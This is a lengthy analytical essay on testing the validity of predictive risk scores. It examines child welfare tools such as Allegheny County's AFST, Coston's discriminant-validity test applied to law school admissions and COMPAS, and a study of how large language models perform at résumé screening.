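Children with high scores are twice as likely to be injured overall as children with low scores, and they are also more likely to be injured within each group. But a child in group A with a low score is slightly more likely to be injured than a child in group B with a high one. Group B has twice as many high scores as group A and fewer than half as many injuries. Researchers can find this problem only by comparing injury rates between groups at the same score.

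The step from the score to the label also needs more evidence. A score can predict injuries fairly well even if its label is poorly chosen. In the health care case, the model trained on costs was also reasonably good at finding illness, so a check like the one in *JAMA Pediatrics* would have supported cost as a proxy. Only a comparison with models trained on other labels showed how much the choice mattered. The same test for the AFST would be to train a second model on injuries and see which children the two models rank differently.

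### Washington's risk ratings and caseworkers' notes

The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) is a form on which caseworkers rate a family's risk factors during an investigation. More than 30 states adopted it, and developers have reused its ratings in newer algorithms. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the ratings with caseworkers' written notes in 2,000 Washington cases, using numerical codes that researchers on an earlier project had assigned to the notes.

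The comparison covers risk factors that appear in both sources. In the table, the first percentage is out of the cases in which the notes described a risk, and the second is out of those in which the notes indicated no risk.

| Risk factor | Risk in notes, "no risk" on WARM | No risk in notes, moderate to high risk on WARM |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
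| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect self | 2.3% | 45.4% |

Economic hardship was also missing from the WARM form in 27.2 percent of the cases where the notes described it. An algorithm trained only on the form would lack this information.

The study stresses that these percentages are not error rates for WARM. The same caseworker completed the form and wrote the notes, sometimes with different questions in mind. For example, after finding that someone sexually abused a child, a caseworker may record a high risk on the form but write in the notes that no danger remains, because the child's main caregiver has since acted to protect the child. Both records can be correct. The mismatch is a problem for developers who treat the form as a complete description of the family, but it does not show which source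 is closer to the truth.

The study also found that the rating of the parent's cooperation with the agency best predicted the overall risk rating. Each additional point of concern about cooperation multiplied the odds of a risk classification by about 1.5, with the other ratings held constant. The ratings of the child's age and the caretaker's stress were also predictors.

Refusing help can be a sign of danger, as when a parent will not keep a violent partner away. But a parent may also be uncooperative because a caseworker is rude or undependable. Every caseworker in an office might mark down such parents the same way, which would make the ratings highly reliable without showing that the children are less safe. Because the overall rating is also a caseworker's judgment, the regression shows what influences caseworkers but cannot show whether cooperation predicts harm.

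### Predicting whether families reunite

Moon and colleagues tested two other common assessments at an agency in the Midwest that works to return children to their parents. In the AAPI, parents answer questions about their attitudes to raising children. In the NCFAS, caseworkers rate the family's home, relationships, safety and readiness for reunification. The study covered 277 families whose cases closed between November 2018 and March 2022. The outcome was whether the child went back to a birth parent, which happened in more than 80 percent of cases.

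Moon and colleagues trained 14 models on different combinations of assessment scores and casenotes. They used software to find 19 recurring topics in the notes and gave the models each family's mix of topics. They held back 30 percent of the families for testing. The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest. The counts in brackets are calculated from the reported rates and test set sizes.

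| Data | Overall accuracy | Non-reunified families identified | Reunified families wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPI | 86.4% | 16.7% (1 of 6) | 2.6% (1 of 38) |
| NCFAS | 80.6% | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 5.4% (3 of 56) |
| AAPI and NCFAS | 82.5% | 0% (0 of 7) | 0% (0 of 33) |
| Casenotes | 70.2% | 35.7% (5 of 14) | 22.9% (16 of 70) |

The high accuracy means little, because another model trained on the AAPI also reached 86.4 percent by predicting that every family would reunite. Moon and colleagues conclude that the assessments are largely irrelevant to discharge outcomes and that casenotes are unsuitable for predicting them.

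The data are too few to support such a broad conclusion. Identifying 1 family out of 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to 64 percent. Moon and colleagues also describe the AAPI model as worse than guessing, because a coin toss would identify half of the non-reunified families, but this comparison leaves out the reunified families. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of them, whereas the model flagged 1 in 38. When both groups are considered, the AAPI and the casenotes each did slightly better than chance, though the difference could easily be luck.

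The models may also have failed to use information that the assessments contained. Moon and colleagues trained them on roughly 100 to 200 real families, supplemented with synthetic cases, and evaluated them at a single cutoff. They avoided the AUC because it averages over cutoffs that an agency might never use. That is a good reason not to rely on the AUC alone, but it would have shown whether families who did not reunite tended to have higher predicted risk, even if few scored above the cutoff.

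Another difficulty is that only 145 of the 277 families had usable AAPI scores. Some parents had refused the assessment, and others were in jail, in the hospital or missing, circumstances that probably also make reunification less likely. The parents and caseworkers who completed the assessments usually wanted the family to reunite, so they may have given favorable answers in nearly every case. The scores would then vary too little for the models to learn much from them, even if the underlying problems were closely related to the outcome.

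Even a large and successful version of this test would be of limited use as a check on risk of harm. Caseworkers and courts decide whether a child goes home, and caseworkers use the assessments and notes as evidence for their recommendations. Scores could therefore predict reunification because officials relied on them. The "not reunified" category also includes families the agency was still trying to reunify while pursuing another plan, so it is not limited to children whom officials had judged unsafe at home.

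## Testing whether a model predicts something it should not

A score that correlates with later injuries may also correlate with something the agency never meant to predict, such as race or age. A correlation between the score and race is not enough to show a problem, because the intended outcome, Y\*, may itself be related to race. Campbell and Fiske compared correlations, whereas Coston's 2026 paper on discriminant validity compares how well a score predicts different outcomes and adds a statistical test.

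A *permissible proxy* is a recorded outcome that an agency would accept as a stand-in for Y\*. An *impermissible proxy*, written Ỹ, is an outcome or attribute that the system should not predict. For a law school that wants to admit students who will succeed, grades and passing the bar exam are permissible proxies, and race and gender are impermissible ones. The school doesn't need to observe Y\*, but the permissible proxies have to reflect Y\* better than Ỹ does.

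A score fails Coston's standard only if it predicts Ỹ as well as the permissible proxies, or better.

### One permissible proxy

The test measures prediction errors with a loss, usually the *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that gave an event an 80 percent chance has a loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not.

A risk score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability, and it would translate into different probabilities for different outcomes. Coston therefore recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, using *Platt scaling*. On a part of the data set aside for this purpose, the evaluator fits the curve

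P(y = 1 | s) = 1 / [1 + exp(A s + B)],

where s is the score, and A and B take new values for each outcome. The same score might become a 60 percent chance of re-arrest and a 28 percent chance of being under 25.

On the remaining data, the evaluator calculates a difference for each person:

Δ = (loss on Ỹ) − (loss on the permissible proxy).

*Loss discriminance* means that Δ is above zero on average, so the score predicts the permissible proxy better. The null hypothesis is *loss indiscriminance*, an average of zero or less. To test it, Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size, gives each rank the sign of its difference and adds the signed ranks. If five people have differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the sum is 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 − 4 = 5, out of a possible 15.

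A high sum gives a low p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favorable if the null hypothesis were true. The score passes if the p-value is at most 0.05. The Wilcoxon test does not require the differences to follow a bell curve, but it tests their average only if they are distributed symmetrically.

### Several proxies or several models

When there are several permissible proxies, the evaluator ranks each person's losses from the best-predicted outcome to the worst. With three proxies, Ỹ gets a rank from 1 to 4. Under Coston's null hypothesis, the four losses are interchangeable and Ỹ's rank would average 2.5. The evaluator shuffles each person's losses among the four outcomes many times, and the score passes if Ỹ's actual average rank is higher than in nearly all of the shuffles.

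Running more tests makes a false pass more likely. With four independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 18.5 percent. Coston limits this overall chance to 5 percent with *Holm's correction*. The smallest of the four p-values must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and that test and all the remaining ones count as failures.

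The correction works only if evaluators decide in advance which models and proxies to test. If an agency keeps adjusting its model until one version passes, that version may have passed by chance.

### Why a failure is inconclusive

The procedure limits the chance of passing a bad score but not the chance of failing a good one. With a small enough sample, 70 percent of valid scores could fail. Coston therefore reads a failure as "not yet falsified", meaning the evaluator has not ruled out the suspected fault. The recommended response is to collect more data and, if the score still fails, to reconsider the label and the prediction task.

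A small sample can plausibly explain a p-value of 0.3, but not one close to 1. A p-value close to 1 is strong evidence in the opposite direction, meaning that losses were lower on Ỹ than on the permissible proxy. Both of Coston's applications produced p-values of about 1, so the cause must be the scores or the test itself.

### Law school admissions

Coston first applied the test to models that an imaginary admissions office might use. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) describes the source of the data, a national study of 27,478 students who entered law school in 1991. Coston's version is missing some records, particularly those of non-white students, and 93 percent of the students in it are white. Everyone in the study had enrolled, whereas an admissions office would score all applicants.

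Coston trained three models to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median, using undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test scores. One was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to recover a student's race (or gender) from the first model's internal representation, and the first is trained to prevent this. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative law school grades and bar passage.

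The logistic regression passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. The model that Coston trained to hide gender passed for gender, but the one trained to hide race still failed for race, with a p-value of about 1. The second model's scores correlated less with race than with any permissible proxy, so someone who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

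### COMPAS

The second application uses data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years. Coston stresses that arrests are a poor measure of crime and that re-arrest serves only as an illustration. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. Courts may have reasons to consider age, but Coston wanted to know whether the scores do more than pick out young defendants.

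The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. With two tests, Holm's correction requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025, so COMPAS narrowly failed for race and therefore failed both tests. If Coston had tested only for race, COMPAS would have passed. An appendix lists race as a pass, with a p-value of "≈ 0", probably because it treats each comparison separately and rounds the p-value.

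Coston also trained a new model to predict re-arrest, using age, sex, current charge and criminal record. It also failed the test for age, which suggests that the result is not specific to COMPAS.

Ordinary performance measures conflict on whether the COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict age. The AUC is 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race, but the average squared error is slightly lower for age than for re-arrest. Coston presents the test as a principled way to resolve such conflicts.

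### How much of the results base rates explain

An outcome that nearly everyone shares is easy to predict, even with a useless score. If a score contains no information, Platt scaling will give everyone the same probability, the outcome's *base rate*. With a base rate of p, the average log loss is then

H(p) = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The cross-entropy loss from predicting the base rate p for everyone is 0.25 for race in the law school data, where p is 0.93, and 0.69 for grades above the median, where p is 0.5. A model trained on random numbers would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades.

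The table compares the log loss gaps that Coston reports with those a random score would produce. A positive gap means a lower loss on the impermissible proxy. The COMPAS figures use an assumed re-arrest rate of 45.1 percent, the rate in the commonly used version of the data. That rate and Coston's reported error rates imply that about 21 percent of defendants were under 25 and 51 percent were Black.

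| Comparison | Reported gap | Gap for a random score |
|---|---|---|
| Law school: grades minus race | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest minus age under 25 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS: re-arrest minus race | −0.03 | about 0 |

Base rates account for almost nine-tenths of the gap for race in the law school data and more than the whole gap for age in the COMPAS data. They have almost no effect on the COMPAS result for race, because about half of the defendants were Black and nearly half of all defendants were re-arrested.

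The rank test has the same problem. A random score would give every law student a 93 percent chance of being white, so the loss on race would be 0.07 for white students and 2.66 for the others. The loss on each measure of grades would be 0.69 for everyone. If fewer than 93 percent of students pass the bar, as seems to be the case, race would be the best-predicted outcome for every white student, or 93 percent of all students. With Coston's model, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent.

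A random score would also pass for gender, so it would get the same two verdicts as Coston's logistic regression. Coston's figures suggest that about 57 percent of the students belong to one gender. If 90 percent of each gender pass the bar exam, gender would be the worst-predicted outcome for 39 percent of students, and its average rank would be about 2.8. This is above 2.5, so the score would pass in a large sample even though it predicts none of the permissible proxies.

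In an appendix, Coston also tested the law school model using high family income as the impermissible proxy, a category that covers about 8 percent of students. The model had an AUC of only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for grades, but its loss was lower on income for 92 percent of students. A random score would also have a lower loss on income for 92 percent of students, who are all those outside the high-income category.

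Other checks in the appendices do not remove the difficulty:

- *Leaving out recalibration.* The logistic regression then passes for race. Coston rightly calls this an artifact of different base rates, but recalibration replaces it with another one.
- *Using squared error instead of log loss.* The reported gap between grades and race is then 0.19, and a random score would produce a gap of about 0.185.
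- *Treating cumulative grades as impermissible.* The model failed this test against first-year grades, as it should. But about half of the students are above the median on both measures, so the check cannot reveal an effect of unequal base rates. A random score would be a better check.

The test result is therefore weak evidence that the model trained to hide race did not hide it. Even if the model had hidden race perfectly, its loss on race would have been only 0.07 for each white student. To get a lower loss on grades, it would have had to assign more than 93 percent probability to the half of the class a student actually ended up in. No model is likely to do that from test scores and undergraduate grades.

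### Comparing each loss with its base rate

A score does not get a higher AUC just because one class is much more common than the other. The AUC supports Coston's conclusion about race in the law school data. The table gives the AUCs of the two adversarial models.

| Outcome | Model trained to hide gender | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Bar passage | 0.76 | 0.65 |
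| Cumulative grades | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The model that ignored race in training predicts race far better than it predicts academic success. Adversarial training removed most of that difference, but the falsification test could not detect the change because both versions of the model fail it.

One way to repair the test is to divide each loss by the loss of a forecast that always gives the base rate. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls this ratio normalized cross-entropy. An uninformative score has a ratio of 1, whatever the base rate, and a perfect score has a ratio of 0. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare models across tasks with different base rates.

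In a rough calculation from Coston's published gaps and correlations, the logistic regression reduces the loss on race by about a quarter to a third, compared with about 4 percent for first-year grades. It would still fail for race, this time for a good reason, because it predicts race better than grades. In the same calculation, COMPAS reduces the loss by about 10 percent for re-arrest and 6 percent for age, so re-arrest becomes the better-predicted outcome. Whether the difference is large enough for COMPAS to pass depends on the individual records.

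To run the repaired test, an evaluator could calculate each person's gain over the base rate for each outcome:

gain = (loss of the base-rate forecast − loss of the recalibrated score) / H(p).

The evaluator would then test whether the average gain is higher for the permissible proxy. A random score has gains of about zero on every outcome, so it would pass only by chance. The test should compare averages, for example by repeatedly resampling the data, rather than ranks. When an outcome is rare, most people have a small gain and a few have a large loss, and ranks ignore the size of those losses.

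Base rates can also change when researchers clean the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the re-arrest rate of 45.1 percent to a data-processing error and puts the corrected rate at 36.2 percent. If the share of young defendants stayed the same, the correction would reduce a random score's gap between re-arrest and age from 0.17 to 0.14. Coston's original test would become easier to pass even if the COMPAS scores stayed the same.

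### Noisy proxies and signal beyond age

A valid score can fail even the repaired test, because race and age are recorded fairly accurately, whereas grades and arrests depend on much besides ability and offending. Suppose unequal schooling leaves students of different races with different levels of preparation for law school. An admissions score that measured preparation perfectly might then predict race better than it predicts first-year grades, which also reflect illness, choice of courses and a professor's standards. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* reports a racial gap in these data, with 78 percent of the African Americans who took the bar exam eventually passing, compared with 97 percent of white students.

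Comparing losses also does not directly answer Coston's question of whether COMPAS scores contain a signal of risk beyond age. A score could be closely related to age and still distinguish, among people of the same age, those with long criminal records from those with none. A more direct test would be to check whether, among defendants of the same age, those with higher scores are re-arrested more often. If they are, the scores contain information about re-arrest that age does not, whatever the result of the falsification test.

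Re-arrest is also a selective label, because the COMPAS data leave out defendants whom judges detained. Coston therefore cautions that the results may not hold for everyone the tool scores.

### Averages that hide an exception

Coston describes the rank test as a way to find out whether a model predicts Ỹ better than any of the permissible proxies, but the average rank cannot establish that. Suppose a child welfare model has three permissible proxies (clinicians' assessments, teachers' reports and hospital injuries), and the impermissible proxy is a family's use of public clinics. For every child, the model predicts the clinicians' assessments and teachers' reports best, then clinic use, then injuries. Clinic use has an average rank of 3, which is above 2.5, so the model passes even though it predicts clinic use better than injuries for every child.

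The evaluator can avoid this by running the one-proxy test against each permissible proxy and passing the model only if it passes all three tests. These tests don't need Holm's correction, because requiring the model to pass all of them keeps the chance of a false overall pass at 5 percent or less. Under this stricter rule, one very noisy permissible proxy could make a good model fail, so an agency would have to decide beforehand whether each proxy is good enough to use.

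### Résumés with known right answers

Coston's test uses outcomes observed in people's lives. Another approach is to construct cases with known right answers. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that some employers use to choose between job applicants.

Castleman and colleagues had language models extract the required and preferred qualifications from 186 job postings and write a base résumé that met exactly the requirements. They created better candidates by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and worse ones by removing up to three required qualifications. They call it *criterion validity* when a screener picks the better candidate, but the study did not measure a criterion in the psychologists' sense, such as job performance.

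To test discriminant validity, researchers reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Some signals were only names, while others were awards or memberships that mentioned a group. Because the qualifications are the same, a model should decline to choose between the two versions. The researchers tested nine language models on the full set of 6,809 pairs.

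The table shows results for software engineering jobs. The first two columns cover pairs in which one candidate was better, and in the remaining cases the model picked the worse candidate.

| Model | Picked the better candidate | Declined to choose | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
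| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |

An employer has to read the columns together, because a program that always declined to choose would have perfect discriminant validity but be useless, much as a random score can pass Coston's test for gender. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to this, declining to choose in a quarter of the cases where one candidate was better. Gemma 3 12B had the opposite fault and usually chose one candidate when the two were equal.

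Small differences were harder to detect. When candidates for the full range of jobs differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B in 44 to 50 percent. For the median model, 93 percent of errors were refusals to choose, so a low rate of correct choices does not mean that a model usually preferred the worse candidate.

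Some of the answers treated as correct are also debatable. In one example, the job posting required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. Castleman and colleagues count this as an error, but the second candidate may have met the requirement through work.

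A model's choice between equally qualified candidates also does not prove that it responded to race or gender, since the wording of one résumé may have affected the choice. Castleman and colleagues therefore compared how often the models chose each group. When the models had to choose, they generally chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When the models could decline to choose and the résumés contained awards or memberships, they wrongly chose White men in 14 percent of equal pairs and the other groups in 24 percent on average. With names alone, the figures were 10 percent and about 11 percent.

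The researchers suggest that developers have overcorrected in trying to remove bias. But names had a small effect, so another possible explanation is that the models treated some awards as real achievements.

An appendix reports the opposite racial pattern for software engineers: when models could decline, they chose White applicants more often than Black ones. This result is unreliable because the appendix's figures by race are identical to its figures by gender for all nine models, which looks like a copying error.

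The models ranked in broadly the same order in two further checks, but they were less accurate. The rate of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower on average for nurse practitioner jobs than for software engineering jobs, and 9 points lower when the researchers started from real résumés posted on Reddit. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

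Changing a résumé shows whether a particular signal affects the decision, which Coston's test cannot do. But the method requires sorting all information into relevant and irrelevant qualifications. If a posting lists a degree from an elite university as a preferred qualification, this method rewards a model for selecting on it, even if the degree mostly reflects family wealth and does little to improve the work. Coston's test could reveal that such a model predicts wealth better than job performance, if the employer had data on both.

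A county could run a similar experiment on a child welfare tool by copying a family's record and changing one entry. In the invented clinic model, changing a family's clinic from private to public would raise the predicted risk from 2 to 18 percent. The county would still need a reason to believe that clinic type is unrelated to harm. Castleman and colleagues settled the equivalent question by treating only the qualifications listed in each job posting as relevant.

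## What audits of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool found

Auditors who obtained Allegheny County's data compared the AFST scores of real people whose records differed in only one entry. They also retrained the model without some of its inputs and examined what happens when the county replaces several children's scores with one label.

### How the developers built the tool

The first version of the AFST, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, consisted of two logistic regression models. One estimated the probability that a child would be removed from home, and the other estimated the probability that the child would be referred again. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child, so the screener could not tell from a score of 15 whether removal or another referral was likely.

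The second version kept only the removal model. Vaithianathan and colleagues built it from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, birth and behavioral health (mental health and addiction services) records. They dropped the first version's public benefits records and most of its behavioral health records because both had changed over time and the training data no longer matched new entries. They added the type of allegation, which screeners had always relied on heavily.

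The developers started with 82,211 records, each describing one child in one referral between April 2010 and July 2014. They trained and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated. The model therefore estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1), the chance that a judge removes a child if the county investigates. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the score in the same way. A screener wants to know the risk of harm if the county does not investigate, but the model predicts removal rather than harm and assumes that the county does investigate.

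There were 451 possible inputs for each child. The developers chose among them with LASSO, a form of logistic regression that penalizes large weights. If p is the probability of removal and x₁ to x₄₅₁ are the inputs, the model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₄₅₁x₄₅₁,

and LASSO picks the weights β that minimize

average log loss + λ (|β₁| + … + |β₄₅₁|).

A larger λ makes more weights exactly zero. LASSO kept 126 of the inputs. The model's AUC was about 0.76, compared with 0.640 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.763 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The developers preferred LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to check and maintain.

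Because the 20 score bands are equal in size, a score is a rank relative to past cases, not a probability. In the test data, about 55 percent of the records with a score of 20 were followed by a removal within two years.

The second version of the tool introduced the high-risk and low-risk protocols. At first, a referral was high-risk if any child scored 18 or more and at least one child was 16 or younger. It was low-risk if every score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12. These rules labeled 24 percent of referrals high-risk and 4 percent low-risk. The county sets the thresholds as a matter of policy and has since widened the low-risk protocol.

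### What the auditors could examine

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization, published its audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, in 2023. The county gave the auditors anonymized records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, as well as the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors mostly analyzed the version in use in July 2021, which they call V2.1.

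The auditors had neither training data nor live data for the version in use when they published, so their figures may not hold for it. Their "V2.1" may be the model that the developers call V3, which Rittenhouse and colleagues date from July 2019. A more serious limit is that the records the auditors describe include no independent measure of harm, such as hospital-treated injuries. All of their accuracy figures are for predicting a child's removal from home.

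The auditors present their work as a study of the values built into the tool's design. They report AUCs and error rates because the developers did, but they do not claim that these numbers establish whether the tool is accurate or fair. Their reason is that the score influences what the agency does, so later removals are not independent evidence that the score was right.

### One label for several children

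The developers mostly tested the model one child at a time, comparing each child's score with whether a judge removed that child, but screeners see one score or label for the whole household. This mismatch is the audit's most important finding about validity, because the reported accuracy is for the individual children's scores, which screeners do not see.

The auditors imagine a family in which a 5-year-old scores 5, a 10-year-old scores 10 and a 15-year-old scores 18. The county has recorded the 5-year-old as the alleged victim. It could show the screener all three scores, only the alleged victim's 5, or only the highest score, 18. Under the county's actual rules, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" and the form defaults to an investigation. The screener does not learn that the 18 belongs to the 15-year-old, or that the alleged victim scored in the bottom quarter.

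The model can appear to perform well or badly on the same family, depending on what a tester counts. The table extends the auditors' example by supposing that a judge later removes one child, and it treats a score of 18 or more as a prediction of removal.

| What the tester compares | A judge removes only the 15-year-old | A judge removes only the 5-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's score with that child's outcome | No errors | One missed removal, one false alarm |
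| The household's score with each child's outcome | Two false alarms | Two false alarms |
| The household's score with any removal in the household | No errors | No errors |

In the last column, the model was wrong about both the five-year-old and the teenager, but a household-level test would count this as a success. The auditors tried six combinations of scores and outcomes on the county's data. The tool often did best when they measured it child by child, as the developers had. When they used household scores or outcomes, the AUC was sometimes lower, the false positive rate was sometimes higher, and the racial gaps were sometimes larger.

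Taking the highest score in a household also makes high scores more common among referrals than among individual children. Each score covers 5 percent of children's records, so 15 percent score 18 to 20. Under the original rules, 24 percent of referrals received the high-risk label, because a household with several children has several chances to reach 18. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would reach 18 39 percent of the time (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is presumably lower, because siblings share many of their family's records.

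The developers also did some evaluation by household. In an appendix, Vaithianathan and colleagues report how well the high-risk label would have worked on referrals held back from training. Their percentages imply that 238 of every 1,000 such referrals would get the label. A judge removed at least one child in 113 of those 238 and none in the other 125. A removal also followed 98 of the referrals without the label. So the label was wrong slightly more often than it was right, and it missed almost half of the referrals that ended in a removal. These figures are more useful than an AUC to a county deciding whether to investigate labeled families by default. But the test cannot detect an error like the one about the five-year-old, because it counts the removal of any child as a success.

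Summarizing a household in one number is not a mistake in itself, because the screener makes one decision for the whole referral, and county policy required staff to assess every child long before the AFST existed. Showing only the alleged victim's score would cause other problems, because the choice of which child to record as the victim is "somewhat arbitrary", according to the county's own documentation. Showing all the scores is feasible, however. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a later tool by the same developers that lists each child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

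### The gap between Black and other households

Under the protocol in force at the time of the audit, 33 percent of Black households would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors, like the county, counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black. Individual scores were distributed similarly in the two groups, except at scores 1 and 20. Most of the gap appeared when the auditors gave each household a single score. Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so household size does not explain the gap.

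This gap does not prove that the score is invalid, because children in Black households may be in more danger. The developers compared predictions with removals and concluded that, if anything, scores were slightly too high for non-Black children relative to Black children. The AUC was a little lower for Black children, at 0.744 compared with 0.774.

Both checks rely on removal as the true outcome. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If officials in Allegheny County have made similar decisions, the model overstates the danger to Black children, and these checks would miss it. Neither the audit nor the developers' report can be used to tell how much of the gap comes from the label.

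### Retraining without disputed records

The auditors retrained the model using the developers' procedure, leaving out one group of inputs at a time. The AUC was 0.739 with all the inputs and 0.737 without juvenile probation records. It was the same without the "ever-in" inputs, which record, for example, whether a person has ever been in the county jail. Leaving out the behavioral health records also made little difference, and leaving out all three groups together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

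A fall of 0.002 in the AUC means the model puts about 20 more of every 10,000 pairs of children in the wrong order. According to the auditors, the developers chose λ by accepting an AUC up to one standard error lower in exchange for a simpler model. The developers' published confidence interval for the second version implies a standard error of about 0.006 on the test data, so a loss of 0.002 is small by their standard.

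The effect on particular families was larger. Without juvenile probation records as an input, the share of families with such a record who were labeled high-risk would have fallen by more than 10 percent. Twenty-seven percent of Black households had a member with a probation record, compared with 9 percent of other households. The AUC can stay almost the same while these labels change because other inputs, such as earlier child welfare cases, carry much of the same information about removal.

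Researchers call this situation *model multiplicity*, meaning that several models perform equally well but treat individuals differently. The auditors conclude that choosing among them is a policy decision. That is right if the models are compared only on their AUC for removal, but evidence about harm could still favor one model. If the model with probation records identified more of the children who later suffered injuries, the county would have a reason to keep those records, and the audit could not have detected it.

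In both the training data and the live data from 2021, the auditors compared people whose inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral health history. Those whose alleged perpetrator had such a history scored zero to three points higher. A three-point increase can raise a score from 15, which leaves the decision to the screener, to 18, which can trigger the high-risk protocol.

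The matched cases prove that this entry can raise a score, but the increase may be justified, since a parent's addiction, for instance, can put a child in danger. The entry's validity is still in doubt because the records come from public agencies, so a parent who sees a private therapist probably has no entry. As with the invented clinic model, the input partly reflects where a family gets its care. To find out whether the extra points correspond to extra danger, researchers would need to compare the children of parents who used public services with the children of parents who used private services for similar conditions, but the county lacks the private records.

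### Objections that better data would not answer

Some of the auditors' objections would apply even if the score predicted harm perfectly. They object that "ever-in" inputs, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, leave families no way to escape their past. A jail stay counts whatever the charge and whether or not a court convicted the parent. The jail input affected 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others.

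The auditors also question the county's stated aim to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", because public databases hold more information about poor families than about others. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers appeal to predictive accuracy in the dispute over disability data, while the auditors appeal to contestable values. The retraining results weaken the developers' argument, since the disputed records add little accuracy in predicting whether a child will be removed from home. But dropping these records would not achieve everything the auditors want. Among referrals that listed five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Dropping the "ever-in" inputs narrowed the gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

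### Whether predicted removal matches the screeners' task

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman et al., 2022) reports on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The workers knew that the model's target differed from their own objective. The model used past records to predict whether a child would be removed from home, while the workers wanted to know whether the allegation, in context, pointed to a danger to the child.

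Workers sometimes judged a family's risk to be lower or higher than its records or score suggested. One screener disregarded a parent's criminal history because the parent had since gone a decade without further offenses and showed other signs of having changed. In another case, workers overrode a high score that seemed to result from including the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In a third, workers sent an investigator despite a low score because the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative, who was not included in the model's data.

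Screeners also distrusted high scores for families with many earlier referrals, and believed some of those referrals were "retaliation reports" by feuding parents. The developers had dropped re-referral as a label partly for this reason, but the second version still used the number of recent referrals as an input, so malicious calls could still raise a child's score. Such counts may well help predict removal on average, but the model cannot distinguish calls arising from a custody dispute from repeated warnings about real danger.

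These interviews are evidence about face validity. They show that people who knew the cases found some scores implausible, but not whether those people were right, because Kawakami and colleagues did not track what happened to the children. The workers also knew little about how the model worked, because its designers had told them little to stop them from manipulating the inputs. Screeners guessed scores before running the tool, and sometimes reran it without a family member to see how the score changed. Their explanations for a particular high score may therefore be wrong.

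*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found much the same complaint. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and lacked information about the context. The study found no principled resistance to such tools.

### Replies from the county and the developers

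The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS published a summary of research on the tool that does not cite the audit. In it, the department discusses Kawakami and colleagues and interprets their findings as evidence that screeners use the score prudently. The department also accepts that staff understood little about how the AFST calculates scores, and promises better training. It raises the idea of showing screeners several scores for different outcomes, which would answer part of the screeners' complaint about the target, provided the outcomes were not all decisions by the agency.

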